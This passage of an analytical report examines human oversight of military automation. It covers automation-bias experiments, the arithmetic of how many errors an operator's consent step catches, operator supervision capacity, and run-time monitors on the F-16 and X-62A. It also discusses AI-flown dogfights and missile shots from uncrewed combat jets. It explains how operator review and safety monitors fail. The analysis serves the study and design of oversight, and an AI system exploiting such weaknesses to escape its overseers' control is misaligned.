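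Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

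People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

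Switching is not necessarily a mistake, though, since the advice was sometimes correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice. The curve therefore shows who relied on advice more, but not whether they relied on it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the errors. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

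| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of such errors when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was correct, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which could explain part of the gap, but a significant difference remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction between the two.

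These error rates probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they appear to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake and had nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice led cadets to change a correct answer about 10% of the time and civilians about 35% of the time, by a rough calculation.

A similar problem affects the last row of the table, which Kahn and colleagues read as equal algorithm aversion in the two groups. The AI's advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the figures would mean that both groups rejected around nine-tenths of its correct advice. Many participants had presumably already given the correct answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may lead people to keep an answer. They also describe the Vincennes shootdown as algorithm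 aversion, but that label fits poorly because the captain acted on mistaken spoken reports.

### How many errors a consent step lets through

The value of a consent step depends on how many of the wrong proposals the operator catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program proposes 200 targets, of which 10 (5%) are wrong and 190 are sound, and that the operator refuses 3% of the sound ones.

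| | Operator catches 60% of errors | Hurried operator catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals approved | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 6 | 2 |
| Sound proposals refused | about 6 | about 6 |
| Wrong share of approved targets | 2.1% | 4.2% |

Without review, 5% of the attacks would be on wrong targets. The hurried operator lowers this only to 4.2%, and rejects nearly three correct targets for every wrong one caught. A human still approves every attack, so both operators would satisfy a rule that requires human approval.

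The number of wrong approvals is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of proposals, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of those errors the operator catches. A better program reduces e, but it may also reduce c. Lyell and Coiera (2016), in a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. In the example, if a better program makes only 5 errors but the operator catches 20% of them instead of 60%, 4 wrong targets still get through, as before.

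In an experiment reported in *Automation*, participants were accurate 83.68% of the time without a decision aid and 88.67% of the time with one that was 88% reliable. People using the aid were therefore only about as accurate as the aid itself. A reviewer with that record probably catches few of the machine's errors, or adds about as many as they remove.

The form of authority matters most when the operator runs out of time. Suppose the careful operator can review only 100 of the 200 proposals before the deadline, and the errors are evenly spread. Under consent, about 92 sound targets and 2 wrong ones go forward, and the other 100 proposals lapse. Under veto, the unreviewed proposals also go forward, which brings the total to about 187 sound targets and 7 wrong ones. A commander who worries more about missing targets than about killing the wrong people will prefer veto, and one with the opposite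 priority will prefer consent.

### How many machines one person can supervise

The time an operator can give to each decision also depends on how many machines they supervise. A standard formula gives the largest number one person can handle:

Number of machines = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

The first quantity is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The second is how long the operator takes to correct it, from understanding the problem to sending the command. If a drone can fly alone for 270 seconds and needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10 drones. While the operator deals with one drone, the other nine fly by themselves, and each gets attention every 300 seconds. If a drone can be left for only 30 seconds, the operator can handle 2.

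This is an upper bound because the formula assumes that the operator works without a pause, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008) explain in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Several studies they cite found that performance drops significantly once people are busy more than 70% of the time. Limiting the operator's busy time to 70% reduces the ten drones in the example to seven, and the two to one.

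It also assumes that the drones need help one after another. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a queue forms when several drones need attention together. If three need help at once, the third waits 60 seconds. If jamming or a new threat affects all ten, the last one waits four and a half minutes. A drone with a navigation problem may be able to circle until the operator is free. But under veto, an attack still waiting for review goes ahead.

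Operators also lose track of what is happening. They may not notice that a drone needs help, and Cummings and Mitchell estimate that the resulting delay can last from seconds to minutes. Both boredom and overload can cause this loss of awareness.

Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the time for each intervention:

Number of machines = time left alone ÷ (intervention time + waiting time) + 1

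An average wait of 30 seconds lowers the capacity in the first example from 10 drones to 5.5, or 5 in practice. Applying the correction to data from a simulation with four drones reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of lost awareness. Veto should remove much of the queueing, since the operator only steps in for exceptions, but the predicted capacity with veto still fell by 36%. Mitchell and colleagues likewise found that lost awareness caused most of the waiting in their experiment.

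Even the corrected figure is meant as a limit, and it assumes that the machines are identical and independent. A simulation with 42 members of the US Navy also suggests a limit. They monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

Intervention time also depends on what the operator must decide. Approving a new route might take a few seconds, whereas judging whether a truck is a missile launcher could take minutes. A claim that one person can control ten drones therefore means little unless it specifies which decisions that person makes. Someone who can easily supervise ten aircraft in flight may be able to check targets for only one or two of them.

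### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to give the operator evidence that does not come from the program under review. Romeo and Conti (2025), a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. A separate camera view of the suspected launcher would help the operator do this, but a confidence score from the same classifier would not, just as the IFF check did not in the Tornado case. Kahn and colleagues also warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

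Some experimental evidence also supports removing the recommendation, as the Tomahawk designers did, although students were faster with the ranking. A compromise would be to show the recommendation only after the operator has made an initial judgement. Both aircraft-identification experiments did this, but neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether the order helps.

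None of these experiments tested an enforced delay, in which the "approve" button stays locked for a few seconds. A delay gives people time to think but doesn't by itself give them new information. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because its classification was likely to change, but a delay would probably do much less when the information on the screen stays the same. A delay also reduces the number of machines one person can supervise. If a lock lengthens each intervention from 30 seconds to 60, the limit in the first example falls from 10 drones to 5.5, even before counting the time drones spend waiting for the operator.

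Test cases are known errors that a supervisor mixes in with the real proposals to see how many the operator catches. They would measure the catch rate, which the arithmetic above depends on and which nobody can learn from a log of approvals. With few test cases, the estimate would be imprecise. If an operator catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Test cases might also keep operators alert by making errors less rare, which would fit Lyell and Coiera's finding, but operators could learn to recognise the test cases. In a live system, test cases would need a reliable block between approval and the weapon, in case the operator approves one.

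Training looks promising, but the evidence is indirect. West Point cadets, who learn about AI at the academy, resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. But the academy also selects its cadets, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more common. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training made the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introductory course could make beginners rely on AI more, if it gives them confidence without showing them how the system fails.

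The content of the training also matters, because the Patriot crews had plenty of training but much of it taught them to trust the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. It also compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that the interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Training therefore can't replace a display that shows the operator the evidence.

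### What students at simulators cannot show

The experiments are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real crew will make mistakes. If a ranking misleads students who have plenty of time and face no danger, designers have reason to worry that it could also mislead people in a command post. It is much riskier to assume that the cadets' 8.3% error rate would hold in a brigade headquarters.

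Real operators know their equipment and train for far longer than an hour and a half, which would make them perform better than the participants. But fear, exhaustion and the belief that an attack is already under way would make them perform worse. Stress may have contributed to the false altitude reports on the Vincennes, for example. An online survey that offers cadets a little course credit cannot recreate those conditions.

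The frequency of errors may matter even more. The aircraft-identification tests gave wrong advice in about half of the rounds that offered any, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that an operator whose program has been right a hundred times in a row would miss more errors than they did. A few minutes of testing also can't show how an operator performs in the tenth hour of a quiet shift.

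The participants also mostly decided alone. Military approvals pass through several people, who can correct each other or, as on the Vincennes, repeat the same mistake. Their superiors set the pace and tell them how far to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, and an operator who follows those procedures may show no automation bias. They propose studying this with experiments on whole teams.

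## Fighters in which software can fly: Auto GCAS and the X-62A

On two versions of the F-16 fighter, control of the aircraft can pass between a pilot and a computer. On ordinary F-16s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. On the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt for research, an AI agent can fly, and the pilots on board can take over from it.

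### How Auto GCAS prevents a crash

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him about his altitude, and his instructor radioed three times from another aircraft, telling him to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). He would have crashed if the system had only given warnings or had waited for his consent.

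Auto GCAS checks whether the jet could still avoid the ground if it began to pull up now, rather than just how low it is, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. According to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, the software uses precise navigation, data on the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, then compares that path with the terrain profile plus a safety buffer. The pilot can dive as steeply as they like until the path no longer clears the buffer. The software then starts the recovery and hands back control once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.

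The software is designed to take over very late. Engineers measure the timing by "time available", the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the engineers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A takeover with less time available doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the Arizona dive, the jet was losing at least 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 1,350 feet of altitude.

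The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, or switch the whole system off. Auto GCAS therefore works by veto, recovering the aircraft if the pilot does nothing. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35A version first prompts the pilot and takes temporary control only if there is no response.

### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot's mission, and third to preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order looks odd for a collision avoidance system, but call it critical to the system's acceptance.

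"Do no harm" mostly determines when the software must stay inactive. It must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. For example, a faulty navigation unit could cause the software to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate hardware and software checks therefore look for faults in the data. "Do not interfere" means that the software does not activate during landings, and that pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for very low flying, which gives less protection.

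The ranking also makes sense if the aim is to save as many pilots as possible. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, in which the jet pulls up with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Suppose a sensitive system could prevent 98% of ground collisions, but false alarms led 30% of pilots to switch it off. If those pilots were as likely to crash as the others, the system would prevent only about 69% of collisions. A less sensitive system that could prevent 90% would save more pilots if everyone left it on.

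### The record so far

Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the highest official count, which appears in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020.

AFRL also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply it could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. This estimate assumes the system is switched on and working, and a count of saves can't confirm it without a count of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway. Judging the nuisance rate would also require a count of needless activations.

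Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures. If the fly-ups are treated as independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence. This mainly shows that the recovery works once it has started, and is weaker evidence about how often the software would miss a real collision or react to one that was not there. Service use also revealed problems that testing had not removed. In an item about the Arizona save, Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes to issues found in the field.

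### Run-time monitors

Auto GCAS is a run-time monitor, a simple, separately verified function that watches a complex controller and takes over when that controller is about to break a limit. The complex controller can be a pilot or a neural network. This is useful for AI because engineers can't test a neural network in every situation it might encounter. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. With a monitor, engineers can concentrate their safety proof on the monitor and its backup manoeuvre. They don't have to repeat that proof whenever somebody retrains the network, although they still need some confidence in the network itself.

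The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues explain this with a car that is driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is no longer safe because it cannot stop in time. The distance it needs is:

Stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 900 ÷ 12 = 75 metres to stop. A monitor that brakes only when the car is 10 metres from a wall acts too late to prevent a crash. Auto GCAS does a similar calculation in three dimensions, with the roll and pull-up in place of the brakes.

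When the limit is close, a monitor can switch to the backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does, or it can adjust the original command just enough to keep the aircraft safe. Switching is easier to build and to explain to pilots, but it can be abrupt. In either case, the monitor protects only against hazards that someone has defined. It also relies on correct sensor data and an accurate model of how the aircraft will move.

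### The layers between the agent and the aircraft

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, also known as VISTA, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The two-seat jet can imitate the handling of other aircraft. An AI agent on board does not move the control surfaces directly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes how commands from an experimental program reach those surfaces. The program calculates a roll rate and a load factor, the number of g the aircraft should pull. A Lockheed Martin module supplies the program with motion data and converts the load factor into a pitch rate. Lower layers then work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. An AI agent's commands presumably follow much the same route.

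The X-62A restricts experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves room for a pilot to recover. It also has a run-time monitor, and crews call its interventions "safety trips". The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that this system dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The safety pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time.

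A sudden handover in a diving fighter could catch the safety pilot off guard. The X-62A reduces this risk by stabilising itself before handing over control. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, still described the handover as "disconcerting", because things seem to get worse before they slowly improve.

| | F-16 with Auto GCAS | X-62A with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what normally flies | The pilot | The agent |
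| What can take over | Software | The safety pilot, or the trips, which then hand over to the safety pilot |
| When | The predicted recovery path is about to meet the terrain | The aircraft nears one of over 200 limits, or the safety pilot decides to step in |
| If no person acts | The software recovers the aircraft and returns control | The agent flies on unless a trip disconnects it |
| Who has the last word | The pilot | The safety pilot |

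In both aircraft, a conscious pilot can overrule the software. They differ most when the pilot does nothing. Auto GCAS can complete its job without help, but the X-62A still needs someone to fly it after a safety trip. Removing its crew would therefore remove a layer of its safety design, which matters for uncrewed aircraft that follow task-level commands.

### Air Combat Evolution, 2022 to 2024

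DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the X-62A in its Air Combat Evolution programme to test whether AI agents could fly a dogfight (close-range air combat). The agents learned by trial and error in what the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, called "billions" of simulations. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the team added such rules before the live flights.

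The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. AFRL counts 12 in that period, split between DARPA's programme and one of its own. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account, gives an example from early test flights. Pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance, which engineers built into the training. The pilots did more than back up the safety trips, because they found a fault that engineers had not written down as a limit.

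In September 2023, the agent flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). If that was the closing speed, a safety pilot would have had about 1.1 seconds before a collision. That is probably too little time to notice a mistake, disconnect the agent and turn away, so safety at the closest point must have depended mostly on earlier decisions by the agent, the opposing pilot and the test planners.

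Sources differ on the number of flights. An Edwards Air Force Base release gives a total of 21 test flights, with over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents flew 21 missions before the dogfights began. The official total is probably the safer figure.

Hefron of DARPA said that the safety pilots never had to take over during the flights leading up to the dogfights, and the Air Force said that pilots did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron declined to disclose who won because the results are classified. A safety trip can disconnect the agent without a pilot's decision, so the reported absence of pilot takeovers doesn't establish that the agent always stayed within its limits.

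The pilots didn't accept everything the agent did. Much of their influence came between flights, when they reported unwanted behaviour and engineers changed the software. The team could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. Approving a new version was therefore an important control point, because the safety pilot would have to supervise an agent that might behave differently from the previous one.

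In early May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat during further test engagements. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot sat behind him and that neither touched the controls.

### A monitor that resists the pilot

In September 2024, researchers used the X-62A to test a monitor on a human pilot. Their system, called Guardrails, gradually replaces the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Singletary and colleagues give this formula:

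Command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The computer repeatedly predicts the path of the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin along that path. The blending factor λ, which is the weight given to the backup command, is close to 0 when that margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero. In an invented example, the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 20 degrees per second, and the backup command is to roll away at 10. With λ at 0.8, the result is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, so the aircraft is commanded to roll away from the area at 4 degrees per second.

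The team completed 14 test points over five flights, and pilots deliberately tried to break the limits in some of them. In one test, the pilot kept rolling towards a virtual boundary for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft did not cross it. It also stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The load factor briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails had no limit for this.

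The jet bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits. The researchers could have reduced this by taking more control away from the pilot, but they chose not to. Designers who leave the pilot partly in charge must either accept some rough flying or have the monitor intervene earlier.

The fourteen successes are encouraging, but they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19% even if the tests were independent and alike. The mathematical guarantee is stronger but applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Pilots could also take over, and in one test the pilot did so and ended the run.

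### From simulated targets to live sensors

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists parts of real combat that the X-62A's dogfights over a test range had not yet covered: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air-to-air combat. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that manoeuvre to avoid incoming missiles, according to Aerospace America. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that test pilots remained on board to disconnect the agent.

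Tests that ended in April 2026 added a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes how an infrared pod tracked a T-38 training jet and sent the data to an agent, which flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. A spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* said that humans had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, while the aircraft's AI did so this time. Authority over locking onto targets thus moved from people to software. A parallel programme tested safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

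The Air Force expects to finish installing a new radar by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. It has received more than 30 proposals for experiments, although the organisers had planned to choose only three for fiscal years 2027 and 2028, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

### When software should outrank the pilot

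Auto GCAS is a strong case for letting software act without permission because the hazard is narrow and measurable, the pilot may be incapacitated, and the correct action is known.

The ground doesn't move, so engineers can map it in advance and test the software against it thousands of times. The right response to it is also nearly always the same. Avoiding other aircraft is harder, and the F-16's system for preventing mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres. In a dogfight, pilots had to judge what was "too aggressive" before anyone could turn that judgement into a rule. A needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and loses some of the pilot's trust, but failing to pull up when necessary can be fatal.

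Requiring a pilot's consent is useless if the pilot is incapacitated. The software cannot directly detect whether a pilot is unconscious, but triggering late partly solves this problem. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a pilot's inaction is evidence that something is wrong. If the software triggered ten seconds earlier, inaction would often mean that the pilot was diving on purpose.

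Auto GCAS takes over from a pilot who does nothing, but the pilot can interrupt the recovery with a deliberate command. A disoriented pilot could therefore cancel a correct recovery and crash. The pilot keeps this right because the sensors can also fail, and then a pilot who can see the ground has better information than the computer. Guardrails goes further because it resists deliberate commands. That is easier to justify for a fixed boundary that people agreed on before take-off than for a danger that software has to recognise during the flight.

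Engineers can also test a monitor before giving it any authority. In Have Raider, an earlier flight test on the same aircraft, the mid-air collision system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding a collision. Comparing the system's records with the pilot's actions could reveal false alarms and missed dangers without the system taking control.

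### Does the argument carry over to choosing targets?

This approach carries over best to software that stops an attack. Anderson (2025) notes in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* that NATO's rules of engagement already contain measurable elements, such as geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe distances and estimates of collateral damage. A monitor could block a weapon aimed inside a safe zone, with "hold fire" as its backup action. It could not protect a hospital missing from its list, just as Auto GCAS cannot avoid a hill missing from its terrain map. An attack that passed the check could still be unlawful.

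Holding fire can be dangerous. On the Vincennes, a rule against firing at any aircraft climbing inside an airway would have stopped the captain from firing, but it would also have protected an attacker who flew the same way. So crews would probably want an override, as F-16 pilots did, and the designers would have to decide who may use it and what evidence that person must see first.

The argument mostly fails for software that starts an attack without a person's approval. Whether an object is a lawful target depends on what it is and what is around it, and people may disguise both. An operator who has not fired may be unconscious or may have decided not to fire, so inaction is much weaker evidence of incapacity than it is in a diving F-16. Handing back the controls can't undo a mistaken attack.

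The amount of testing would also have to be far greater. Suppose a program classified 1,670 friendly aircraft without an error, matching the number of fly-ups in the Auto GCAS tests. Its true error rate could still be about 1 in 560. Over the 41,000 coalition sorties flown during the invasion of Iraq, a program with that error rate would classify more than 70 friendly aircraft as hostile.

Defence against incoming missiles comes closest to meeting the three conditions. There may be too little time for any person to act, and the response is usually to shoot. But the hazard is measurable only if the software can reliably tell a missile from everything else, and the Patriot that classified an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile failed to do so. Telling them apart is easier for a close-in gun that reacts only to small, fast objects on course for the ship than for a battery that covers a large area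 full of friendly aircraft.

The 2026 intercepts leave the question open for fighters because the agent did not have to work out whether its target was hostile. It used live infrared data to lock onto and fly towards a T-38 that the testers had sent up for the purpose.

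## Uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters

The X-62A flies with a safety pilot who can disconnect the software. The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed combat jets, which people can control only over a data link. It calls them collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) and wants them to fly alongside crewed fighters, mainly in air-to-air combat. They would carry extra missiles and extend the fighters' sensor reach, and some might also scout or jam enemy equipment.

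The Air Force ordered General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury into production in June 2026. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the service wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 eventually. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that an Air Force colonel put their price at a third of an F-35A's, which works out to roughly $28 million each. Commanders can risk a jet at that price more readily than a crewed one. The Air Force can also buy more of them, so each controller may have more aircraft to supervise.

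### Three missile shots

Three of these aircraft fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, between December 2025 and November 2026. The earliest and best-documented shot was by an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force.

Boeing (2025) reports that three aircraft took off from separate places for the test at Woomera. Once they were airborne, an operator aboard an E-7A, a radar and command aircraft, took "custodianship" of the MQ-28. An F/A-18F fighter flew in formation with the MQ-28 and identified and tracked the target. All three aircraft shared the targeting data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, the E-7A operator authorised the attack, and the missile destroyed the target, a jet-powered drone.

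This was consent, but the person who authorised the shot was in a different aircraft from the sensors that identified the target. The E-7A has its own powerful radar, so its operator may have been able to compare the fighter's track with an independent one, which the Patriot crew in 2003 could not do. Boeing doesn't mention such a check. It calls the event an "autonomous weapon engagement", although a human gave permission to fire.

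Anduril's account of the YFQ-44A shot in July 2026 is much shorter. The jet took off from Edwards Air Force Base, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired "as instructed". The operator's order makes this another case of consent. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force disclosed where the operator sat or whose sensor data the track represented, and the Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, declined to give more details.

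The target was digital, with no physical aircraft to hit, so the track presumably came from a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson told Military Times reporter Stassis that the missile was inert, which probably means it had no explosive warhead.

The YFQ-42A also fired at a digital target, over the China Lake range in California in November 2026. It was the first CCA to release a weapon from an internal bay, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force statement saying earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. The published accounts don't identify who gave the command to fire.

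| | MQ-28, December 2025 | YFQ-44A, July 2026 | YFQ-42A, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the shot | An operator | An operator | Not disclosed, but programme policy requires a human operator |
| From where | Aboard an E-7A | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| On whose sensor data | The F/A-18F's | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Target | Target drone | Digital | Digital |

A digital target can test the path from the operator's command to the missile and show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but it cannot show whether a real sensor would have found an enemy or whether anyone would have recognised a friendly aircraft in time. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, points out that Australia and Turkey both used physical target drones. Even at Woomera, everyone knew beforehand that there was a target on the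 range. Boeing and the US Air Force also did not publish how long the operators had to decide, or whether they could have stopped the attack after ordering it.

### "Exclusively" human and "autonomously" executed

The U.S. Air Force's release on the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, contains two statements that seem to conflict. The service promises that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon belongs "exclusively" to a human operator. But General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapon programmes, says the tests show that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

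After an operator orders an attack on a particular aircraft, software can carry out the remaining steps on that one order. It can fly the jet to a suitable firing position, pass the target's location to the missile, open the bay doors if the jet has them, and release the missile at the right moment. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* presents the test as a complete sequence that the aircraft ran after a person had authorised it.

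White's phrase does not specify how much a pilot may authorise at once. "Attack track 17" authorises one attack on one object, while "Attack any hostile aircraft in this area for the next ten minutes" sets limits and lets the software choose the targets. A jet that obeyed either order would be running the sequence within pilot-defined parameters. But under the second order, a human would hold the release decision only if defining the area counted as making that decision. The Air Force's unqualified promise and Anduril's account of the July shot, in which the operator ordered an attack on one target, both suggest the narrower meaning, but the press release does not define the parameters.

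Even permission to attack a single track can go out of date. If the drone needs 90 seconds to reach its firing position and the target flies at 250 metres per second, the target will have moved 22.5 kilometres by the time the missile leaves, and a friendly fighter may have entered the same airspace. If the drone is already in position and needs only five seconds, the target moves 1.25 kilometres. An early approval resembles a preset limit more closely as the delay grows.

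A specification would therefore need to state when the permission expires and whether it lapses if the sensors lose the target, since the track that reappears may belong to a different aircraft. For long delays, the designers could also require a second confirmation just before release, but this would require another message over a link that the enemy may be jamming.

The release also states that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". No radio link can guarantee constant contact, so the operator's control depends on what the aircraft does with an existing attack order when the link fails. This problem occurs regularly with attack drones in Ukraine.

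The promise not to employ weapons autonomously is the programme's own policy, but some press coverage makes it sound stronger. Defence Leaders' *US Air Force Fires Live Missile from Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, for example, changes "will not" to "cannot", which suggests a technical or legal barrier. White's statement suggests that much of the technical ability exists. Software that can run the whole sequence after an order could presumably run it without one if somebody removed the requirement for an order.

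*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as setting guidelines for both semi-autonomous and autonomous systems, and counts these aircraft within its scope. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Reports that US rules forbid autonomous release confuse it with the Air Force programme's own policy. If Air Force leaders dropped that policy, the aircraft would still have to satisfy the directive, which is a different and more detailed test.

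### Orders that leave the flying to software

A pilot with a joystick decides every turn. A pilot using an ordinary autopilot sets a heading and an altitude and can predict what the aircraft will do. A task-level command specifies a task, such as patrolling an area, and the software chooses the manoeuvres.

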